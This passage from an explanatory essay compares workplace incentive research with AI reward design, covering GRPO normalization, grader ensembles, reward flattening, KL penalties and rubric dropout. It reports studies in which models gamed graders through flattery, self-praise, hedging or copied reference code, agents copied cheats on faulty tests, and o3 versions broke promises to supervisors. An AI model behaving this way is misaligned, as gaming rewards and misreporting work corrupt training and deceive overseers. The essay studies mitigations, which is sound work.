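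Suppose four answers to one request score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four answers to another score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The second group is nearly level, yet in both groups the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Now suppose the lowest answer in each group adds some flattery, which raises its score by 0.04:

| Lowest answer's advantage | Before flattery | After flattery |
|---|---|---|
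| Scores far apart | −1.34 | −1.28 |
| Scores close together | −1.34 | 1.34 |
| Scores far apart, without the division | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Scores close together, without the division | −0.015 | 0.015 |

In the close group, flattery lifts the answer from last place to first, much as a small trick could lift Bea above Anders. Training then encourages the flattering answer as strongly as it would encourage the best answer in a group with large real differences. If the advantage isn't divided by the standard deviation, flattery adds 0.03 to it in either group, so training encourages the flattering answer only slightly.

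GRPO is looser than a forced distribution because it doesn't fix how many answers do well and it allows ties. If every answer in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request, so developers have a reason to want graders that make fine distinctions. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) evaluates graders partly by how many pairs of answers they fail to tell apart and how many groups provide no learning signal.

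Some developers rule out ties. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes arranging 16 answers in a ring and having a language model compare each answer with its neighbors. This produces a forced ranking with 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The trained model gained 13.2 points on a coding test, but the reward also covered repetition, consistent script and length, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the ranking.

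A forced choice between two nearly equal options can also be mostly noise. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to an action. In one version, a judge saw the real response and the model's prediction and had to pick the real one. When the two were almost identical, the judge's choice was an unreliable training signal.

#### Dropping the division

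Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to requests that are very easy or very hard. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If four of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.5 and 0.875.

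Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation, along with a separate division by the length of each answer, and trained a small model on mathematics problems with and without these changes. With them, the model reasoned about as well, and its wrong answers were much shorter. The shorter answers probably came from the second change, because dividing by length had reduced the penalty for long wrong answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about the division by the standard deviation. It also used an automatic check of the final answer, which flattery could not affect.

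*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports a narrower comparison, in which removing only the division by the standard deviation raised an eight-billion-parameter model's scores for faithfully expressing its uncertainty by an average of 0.06. This supports dropping the division, but the comparison covers only one model and does not measure reward hacking.

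There are also reasons to keep the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the extra weight follows from GRPO's objective, and that training has the same endpoint with or without the division: the model solves every request. A developer might also want the extra weight on hard requests, where the model has the most to learn.

Cheating may also earn the largest reward on hard requests. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors, found that smaller models often copied the reference program instead of writing their own. If seven honest attempts fail and one copied program passes, the copy gets the advantage of 2.65. The paper gives this as a likely reason why copying spread. The developers switched to a more capable starting model, and when it also used shortcuts, they gave zero reward to any answer that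 used certain ready-made functions.

#### Treating close scores as ties

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, tested nearly the opposite of a forced ranking. They argue that popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and that training then exploits whatever causes the difference. When the request was to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner, one reward model scored Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not, scored −18.8, higher than Farah. On a larger set of requests, the same reward model scored good answers above bad ones 99 percent of the time but treated equally good answers as equal only 42 percent of the time.

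Their method scores each answer several times with small random parts of the reward model switched off, to measure how much the score varies. It then clusters answers with similar scores and gives every answer in a cluster the same whole-number reward. If it clustered the close answers in the example above, including the flattering one at 0.54, flattery would earn no extra reward.

To test this, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons between answers. In 80 percent of them, the preferred answer was the one that followed the instructions correctly. In the other 20 percent, it was the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". A model trained on the raw scores followed instructions better at first, but then hedged more and more and got worse at the task. A model trained on clustered scores hedged less and kept its performance.

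The researchers also tried clustering with four existing reward models. Clustering gave clearly better results in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. They counted a difference as clear if it exceeded one standard deviation across three runs, which is a fairly weak standard. Every comparison also started from the same model. The hedging experiment is more useful here because the researchers knew which quality was spurious.

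### Combining several graders

A developer can also combine the scores of several reward models, as a calibration committee combines the opinions of several managers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built ensembles of five reward models each. The models in some ensembles were trained separately throughout, while those in others shared the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text, and differed only in the final stage.

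In one test, the reward models picked the best of many candidate summaries, and ensembles with more independent members made better picks. A larger evaluator preferred the pick to an ordinary summary 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model chose, 87.3 percent for an ensemble whose members shared early training, and 90 percent for one whose members were trained separately.

But ensembles did not stop tricks that all their members rewarded. In the human comparisons used to build one set of reward models, about 8 percent of answers were lists, and raters preferred them no more often than other answers. After training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual consistency, the model wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

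Averaging scores from several graders shrinks an error made by one of them but not an error they all share. If flattery adds 0.04 to the score from one grader in five, the average rises by only 0.008, and the lowest answer in the close group stays last. If it adds 0.04 to all five scores, the average rises by 0.04 and that answer comes first, just as it would with one grader. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out but training still converges on any bias that the members share.

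Newer experiments with language models as graders are consistent with this. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on grade-school mathematics by asking a grader whether each answer was correct, without giving the grader the right answer. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent. With further training, the grader's scores kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had started to fill its solutions with empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging four different graders made the scores steadier, but accuracy still collapsed because most of the graders accepted the same kind of assurance.

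Giving the grader some of the right answers worked better than adding more graders. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the grader the right answer on 10 percent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with only 1 percent it slipped slightly. This is similar to auditing a few of Carlos's closed complaints at random, and it requires somebody to know the right answer to at least some requests.

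More capable graders can have the same weakness. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against one kind of judge learned to give deceptive answers that also scored well on a widely used benchmark. If a second grader overrates the same answers as the first, adding it to the committee helps little.

Averaging can also give too much influence to a poor grader. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model on medical questions, using judges that scored each answer against a list of criteria. With only the judge varied, the trained model's score on a separate medical test ranged from 0.296 to 0.339. Averaging two judges that had produced 0.296 and 0.338 on their own gave 0.307, so using only the better judge would have produced a higher score. However, a developer may not know in advance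 which judge is better.

All the judges in one comparison also encouraged longer answers. Before training, 4 percent of the model's answers reached 4,000 characters. After training, the share ranged from 16 to 97 percent, depending on the judge. Averaging the judges' scores would still have rewarded length.

### Limiting how much a high score can pay

Pay compression makes it less worthwhile to push a rating higher. A developer can do something similar by flattening the reward at high scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare each answer's score with the score of an answer from the starting model, and convert the difference d into

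reward = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

The reward always lies between 0 and 1. Raising d from 0 to 1 increases it from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising d from 4 to 5 adds only about 0.01. An answer therefore gains a lot by becoming better than the starting model's and very little by raising an already high score. This makes sense if high scores are the least reliable. In the experiments, the converted scores matched an outside judge's opinion fairly well up to about 0.8, and less well above that.

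The researchers compared this with other ways of handling the reward. They trained a two-billion-parameter model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. A separate language model then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's, adjusting for length. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement.

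| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.1% |
| Cutting off scores more than one standard deviation from the average | 0.0% |
| Merging five reward models into one | 60.7% |
| Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Flattening with the formula above | 70.8% |

Training on the raw scores ruined the model. In one example, it answered a request for a presentation on computer chips in aerospace with a string of impressive but meaningless technical phrases. Cutting off extreme scores did not help, possibly because the average rose during training and the cutoff rose with it. A fixed ceiling on the reward did reduce hacking. When Fu and colleagues doubled the length of training, the win rate held up under the flattening formula but declined under the two next-best methods.

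These large gains don't carry over fully to GRPO. With one eight-billion-parameter model, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 under raw scores and ended near 0.62 under flattened ones. With another model, raw scores did slightly better, at 0.84 compared with 0.81. The researchers think flattening helps mainly by making the critic's job easier, and GRPO has no critic. GRPO's division may also undo some of the flattening by spreading close scores apart again. Halving every score under GRPO, for example, would leave all the advantages unchanged.

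#### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

Developers also commonly subtract a penalty for changing the model too much. Training then maximizes

average score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from their starting values. Raising β tenfold has the same effect on the best outcome as dividing every score by ten, so the penalty works much like a lower pay slope b in the earlier illustration.

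In theory, complete training multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by e^(difference in score ÷ β). If flattery adds 0.04 to the score and β is 0.01, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer over an equally good plain one by about 55. If β is 0.1, it multiplies them by only about 1.5. But a higher β also weakens the effect of a real improvement worth 0.04 by the same amount, just as flatter pay discourages work along with lobbying.

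A stronger penalty can still help if large score gains are mostly spurious. Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's scores but raised the win rate. In one comparison by Viswanathan and colleagues, training with a weak penalty lowered a model's mathematics score from 47.2 to 39.5, while training with a penalty five times as strong raised it to 48.5. However, Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the model to change when the scores are right.

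### Drawing the criteria at random

In an experiment by de Janvry and colleagues, Chinese civil servants did better work when they did not know which supervisor would evaluate them. The nearest test in AI training hides the criteria instead of the evaluator's identity. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Some criteria were generic, such as whether the answer was well organized, and a model could meet these on every question by opening with a tidy list.

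At each training step, the researchers removed a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria from the reward. They scored all answers to the same request on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stayed fair. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, about twenty times as expensive as the training judge, graded the model on separate questions using the full list of criteria.

When all criteria always counted, the medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at about 31 percent and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72 percent. Removing criteria at random reduced this kind of decline without stopping it:

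| Criteria removed | Medical score, late in training | Science score, late in training | Fall in science score from its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

These figures are for the largest model, with eight billion parameters. The best score reached at any point was about the same with or without random removal, so a developer who could tell when to stop would gain little from random removal. Knowing when to stop requires regular checks by a better judge, which may be too expensive.

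Random removal works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria all ask for good organization and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5 percent of the time. Similarly, hiding whether Ruth or Omar will set the bonuses would not discourage Carlos from a trick that works on both. To address this problem, Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together, and the stronger judge's scores improved further.

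It is less clear why random removal helps. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, random removal leaves the relative size of the average advantages unchanged, so a trick is still rewarded as much relative to good work as before. But random removal adds noise, mainly for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this makes narrow tricks harder to learn, but they call this an intuition, not an established explanation.

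Developers can also vary the grader or its instructions. *AgentTune* (2026), a set of tools for training models that use software, draws the judge's instructions at random for each call so that a model cannot adapt to one fixed version. This judge is mainly for evaluation reports rather than training. *LASeR* (2024) chose at random among several reward models as a baseline for a more selective method. Training with random choice took longer to converge and ran for 25 rounds, compared with 10 for methods such as an ensemble. No published experiment appears to have drawn whole graders at random and measured whether the trained model flattered them less.

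### Giving no reward for a disputed quality

A seniority rule keeps disputed judgments from affecting rewards. AI training has no natural counterpart to length of service, but a developer can achieve the same effect by ignoring scores on which graders disagree. In the *Judging the Judges* experiments, when two judges' scores for an answer were too far apart, the researchers replaced the answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. This made the answer's advantage zero, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

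With a simple average of two judges, the model scored 0.307 on the medical test. When the researchers also ignored disputed answers, it scored 0.347, slightly above the 0.339 with the best single judge. The gain over simple averaging is large, given that only about 5 percent of answers were disputed. A version that also gave more weight to confident judges scored 0.364, but one of its two training judges also graded the test, which may have helped it. On a science test, the best combination scored 0.412, barely above the 0.406 with the best single judge.

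Unlike a seniority rule, which excludes a whole kind of judgment, this rule ignores only particular answers. It also does nothing about flattery that raises both judges' scores. No one seems to have run a closer test, which would leave a quality that raters dispute, such as warmth, out of the reward entirely and measure the effect on flattery and on the rest of the answer.

Some developers instead use fixed checks that a judge cannot overrule. *AgentTune* caps an answer's score at 0.2 if the answer shares no words with the documents it should rely on, however highly the judge rates it. After the model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* learned to raise its score by praising its own output, the developers based part of the reward on an automatic check of correctness. Unlike a seniority rule, such checks still reward performance.

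Such rules can also distort the model's work, as Sears's pay plan distorted its mechanics' work. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes attempts to stop a model from reasoning at unnecessary length. The first rule rewarded the shortest reasoning, and the model stopped reasoning altogether. A second rule, which penalized reasoning that was either too long or too short, shortened the reasoning by 60 percent but lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by more than 25 points. The final rule penalized only excessive length.

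## Which findings carry over to AI reward signals

Most workplace findings assume that people want money, have limited hours and can resign. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that AI agents (models that use tools and act with little supervision) differ from people in many ways. They can work longer and take in large amounts of information at once, but they also make things up and exploit flaws in how their work is scored. A workplace finding should therefore carry over to training only if the assumption behind it also holds for the model, or if something else in training has the same effect.

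### Is a reward like an employment contract?

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that AI designers can learn from the economics of contracts. Neither employment contracts nor the rules that assign rewards to an AI system cover every situation, because the people who write them cannot think of everything and some of what they want is too hard to measure. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle around the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should expect errors in their rewards and plan for them, just as economists look for the best incomplete contract. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same view to language models but considers its specific implications underexplored.

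Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out where the analogy is weak. Employees have their own aims before they sign a contract, whereas designers set an AI system's goal and do not bargain with it over the reward. Employees also know about obligations that the contract leaves out. Someone paid for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase in the way because law and custom penalize breaking it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Still, once the reward differs from what people want, the system and its designers have conflicting interests, and the economics of incentives applies.

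In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) objects to treating a reward as something a model wants. In the training methods the essay covers, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a bin becomes more inclined to pick up trash, but it need not value the reward itself and might have no reason to press a button that delivered rewards directly. By this account, a model flatters because flattering answers scored well in the past, not because it expects a reward the way Carlos expects a bonus for flattering Ruth.

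Others think a model can come to pursue the reward. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, records the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of training algorithms. Turner has since accepted that one argument in his essay applies poorly to language models, because they have already read about rewards before reward-based training begins.

The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart because they behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. The other set swapped these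 preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Training made the model much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader, at least in this kind of task. In this respect the model behaved rather like Carlos, though the experiment doesn't show whether it valued the reward for its own sake.

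Several of the findings carry over regardless of the disagreement about whether models anticipate their scores. If flattery earns a higher score, training makes it more common whether or not the model expects that score. The disagreement matters for findings about what people do because they expect to be evaluated, such as the effect of hiding the evaluator.

### Influence and its payoff

People lobby more when they gain more from it, and this finding is likely to carry over to AI reward signals. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on human ratings makes a model agree more often with users' mistakes. With light training, agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than answers that correct the user. With heavier training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough to raise it.

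For example, suppose a user gives a wrong date, and the starting model agrees with it 20 percent of the time. Agreeing answers score 0.1 more than correcting ones, and the penalty β for moving away from the starting model is 0.05. Training to completion multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, so the model ends up agreeing 65 percent of the time. If the gap in scores were 0.2, it would agree 93 percent of the time. If correcting answers scored 0.1 more instead, agreement would fall to 3 percent. The starting model's accuracy on the date also matters. If it agreed only 1 percent of the time, training with a gap of 0.1 would raise that to just 7 percent.

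Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score and less common on the rest.

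A larger reward does not always make a model learn an exploit faster. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus to its score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. They trained a four-billion-parameter model in eight such settings, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six. In one setting, the share of high-scoring answers in the rewarded format took about 140 training steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The model had difficulty producing that format, which Wang and colleagues think limited the speed. GRPO may also have contributed, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes much of the difference between small and large bonuses.

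A model also has to produce a trick before training can reward it, whereas Carlos can think one up. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, models started exploiting a bonus between steps 68 and 478, and they did so earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) considers how often the model writes a certain kind of worthless answer and how often the judge accepts it. At rates of 4 and 10 percent, one answer in 250 earns an undeserved reward. That came to about 300 such rewards over a full training run, roughly the number at which a model had exploited another judge. A developer who knows both rates can estimate in advance which flaws in a judge matter most.

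### Close calls and shared biases

In AI training, as in firms, a rule that forces graders to separate nearly equal work is likely to reward irrelevant differences. This can happen whenever a grader must choose and quality doesn't settle the choice. One irrelevant difference is the order in which a judge sees two answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, among eight AI judges, the less accurate ones changed their verdicts far more often when the answers swapped places. A model can't exploit the order if the developer randomizes it, but it can still exploit length, tone or flattery.

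Not all developers see forced rankings as a risk. *AgentTune* lists a setting that makes the judge rank all answers without ties among the defenses against reward hacking. Ranking may well help when answers clearly differ, so a developer could require a ranking in those cases and treat only close scores as ties, as Viswanathan and colleagues do.

Reviewers with the same bias as the original grader are likely to leave it uncorrected. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI judges from seven companies on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct. The judges tended to be wrong about the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as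 much information:

independent judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

where k is the number of judges. For these nine the result is about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could raise it above 2.6. The whole panel was right 72.0 percent of the time on one set of questions, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. On another set it did worse than its best member, at 77.7 and 84.2 percent. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time. By Kohli's estimate, a panel of ten people would be worth four to six independent judges, so human reviewers share errors too, but less.

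*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Errors overlapped even more among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. Asking one model several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between one model's repeated votes, so five votes would provide barely more evidence than one.

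These studies tested how well panels judge, but not what happens to a model trained on their scores. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that when judges share a distrust of a certain kind of answer, a model trained on their scores can learn to withhold such answers, even when it knows they are correct. Using a panel of judges does not remove the problem.

### Raters are employees too

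People who rate answers for a living have pay and reputations to protect, so the findings on leniency and calibration should apply to them directly, whatever the model is like. If a developer pays raters according to how often they agree with colleagues, Prendergast and Topel's theory predicts that they will choose the answer they expect colleagues to choose. The developer would then see high agreement but learn less about what each rater thought.

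A rater's leniency does less damage in training than in a firm if it is the same for every answer. A rater who adds 0.1 to every score in a GRPO group also raises the group's average by 0.1, so no answer's advantage changes. Leniency toward only some answers does more harm, and some AI judges are lenient in this way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges, describes a weak judge that wrongly accepted answers more often than it wrongly rejected them. On science questions, the error rates were 19.8 percent and 4.4 percent, respectively.

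In the experiment by Marchegiani and colleagues, undeserved rejection reduced people's motivation more than undeserved rewards did. That result depends on disappointment, so it probably doesn't carry over to models. Wrongly rejecting a good answer mainly slows training, unless the judge is biased against a whole kind of answer. Accepting a bad answer can teach the model a way to fool the judge.

The choice of raters may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model becomes more sycophantic if the people who write the questions also rate the answers, because they will favor answers that repeat their own mistakes. Separate raters would share those mistakes less often. Nobody appears to have tested this.

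### Weaker rewards and hidden graders

Pay compression carries over to AI rewards if the measured quality can improve at the expense of an unmeasured one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount the economists Holmström and Milgrom's argument for paying teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding test scores, so that teachers do not neglect creative problem-solving and other things that tests miss. Similarly, a developer might reward a self-driving car less strongly for speed because cooperation with other drivers is harder to score. If the score covers everything that matters, weaker rewards only reduce the pressure on the model to improve.

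Hiding which grader will evaluate the work helps only against biases that the graders do not share. Choosing one of two graders at random halves the average gain from flattery if only one of them rewards it, but does not change the gain if both do. AI judges' errors overlap, which suggests that they share many biases, so choosing among them at random may achieve little.

The model must also be unable to tell which grader will score its answer. The Chinese civil servants in the study by de Janvry and colleagues couldn't find out who would evaluate them, but a request to a model can contain clues about the grader. If the task is programming, for instance, automatic tests will probably decide the reward. The o3 results suggest that a model late in training might use such clues, much as Carlos would if he noticed that Omar always handled the December bonuses. A developer could reduce this risk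 by choosing graders at random within each kind of task.

### Agents that can affect one another

The findings on sabotage and teamwork matter mainly when developers train or use several agents together. In ordinary GRPO training, the model writes each answer in a group without seeing the others, so it can neither sabotage a competing answer nor refuse to help with it.

It is unclear whether such agents would harm each other. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) put models in competition and found that a fair judge reduced their competitive behavior, while a biased judge led to more flattery. *neuralFOMO* (2025) let each of eight models divide points between itself and a peer, and found envy-like choices in only some situations. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents tended to cooperate when they played several rounds and one side's gain was not the other's loss.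 That last result is consistent with workplace evidence that fixed bonus pools discourage coworkers from helping each other.

There is stronger evidence that cheating can spread among agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid forbade them to write code to fit the test and told them to report any task they could not complete. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code. If the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

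Vaid then changed what the agents learned about the cheat:

| What the agents saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them may mean little. Agents seem to have treated an accepted cheat as permission, but the record also gave them working code to imitate, which may be why many copied even a rejected cheat. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A committee that corrects a bad rating may therefore still do harm if it leaves the example visible to others.

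In networks of 256 agents, where each saw six neighbors' code, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Models also differed in how they responded to seeing an accepted cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold in other settings, since Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

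In these experiments, agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent after seeing an empty record. The effect mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. The experiments involved no training, and they concern contagion rather than sabotage because no agent lowered a teammate's score.

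Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that training on coding tasks could teach an agent to cheat, and that other agents, including stronger ones, could then pick up the strategy from it. Systems that divided work among agents could also send more tasks to the cheaters, much as a firm might promote an employee because he marks open complaints as closed. Anderson concludes more generally in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

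### Effects that depend on being an employee

Workplace effects that depend on morale or on workers changing jobs are unlikely to carry over to AI reward signals. Indian factory workers produced less when they couldn't see why coworkers earned more, German students resented a forced distribution of ratings in teams, and many Wisconsin teachers moved to districts that paid for quality. A model in ordinary training has no information about other models' rewards, and its output changes only as the training algorithm adjusts it. It also cannot resign or choose another developer. A language model might still imitate a resentful employee if someone told it that its reward was unfair, because it has learned from human writing.

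Seniority itself is also unlikely to matter. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) applies the economics of employment to long-lived AI assistants, but it treats tenure and loyalty as features of an agent's behavior and does not claim that the agent wants tenure or feels loyalty. Developers can keep disputed judgments out of the reward without using seniority.

The loss of working time also carries over poorly to AI models. In the experiment by Corgnet and colleagues, exaggerating froze an employee's screen for 30 seconds. A model can put a correct solution and a compliment in the same answer, so the compliment takes space from the solution only if the answer has a length limit. Quality may still suffer when training rewards self-praise at the expense of the task, as it did in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. The untrained model scored 31.7 on a test of following instructions, a model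 trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and one rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7.

| Workplace finding | What it requires | Does a model in training meet this? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence grows with its payoff | Success makes influence more common | Yes, once the model has produced the behavior | Likely |
| Forced distinctions reward irrelevant differences | Graders must separate nearly equal work | Yes, where scores allow few ties | Likely |
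| Reviewers do not correct biases they share | Reviewers make the same mistakes | Yes, with most panels of AI judges | Likely |
| Raters are lenient or bunch their ratings | Raters have their own interests to protect | Human raters do | Likely for human raters |
| Weaker incentives protect unmeasured work | Measured work can crowd out other work | Only if the score leaves something out | Conditional |
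| Hiding the evaluator reduces influence | Evaluators differ and stay hidden | Depends on the graders and the request | Conditional |
| Competition leads to sabotage and less help | Rivals can affect each other's results | Only if agents work or train together | Conditional |
| Unfair pay lowers morale and makes people leave | Employees compare pay and can quit | No | Unlikely |
| Seniority rules reduce lobbying | Length of service has a meaning | No | Unlikely |
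| Influence uses up working time | Work and influence compete for hours | Rarely | Unlikely |

### What developers can do that firms cannot

A developer can train the same starting model again and change only the grader, whereas the utility cannot make Carlos repeat a year under a different supervisor. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes four main training runs that were identical except for the judge. The researchers also rescored the same answers using three stronger judges from different companies, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed that it was. Because the answers and criteria stayed the same, any gap between the scores came from the judges. The comparison shows where the training judge was too generous, but the stronger judges may share some of its mistakes, as Kohli's unanimous panels did.

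Developers can test whether they would notice a bias by creating one on purpose, which an employer could hardly do with a human evaluator. Wang and colleagues gave an AI auditor the answers and scores from six training runs in which models exploited planted bonuses, without telling it about the bonuses. The auditor compared early answers with later ones and found the problem in every run, on average within 20 training steps of when the exploitation began. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six.

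Finally, a developer may be able to subtract exactly the extra reward that flattery receives. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest correction that stops agreement with mistaken users from rising is a penalty on agreeing answers. In the example of the wrong date, where agreeing answers scored 0.1 more, the penalty would be 0.1. Unlike the manager in Powell's model, who subtracts the usual slant from everything she hears, the developer would penalize only the answers that agree with the mistake. This requires a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a user's mistake, and a model could learn to fool that check too.
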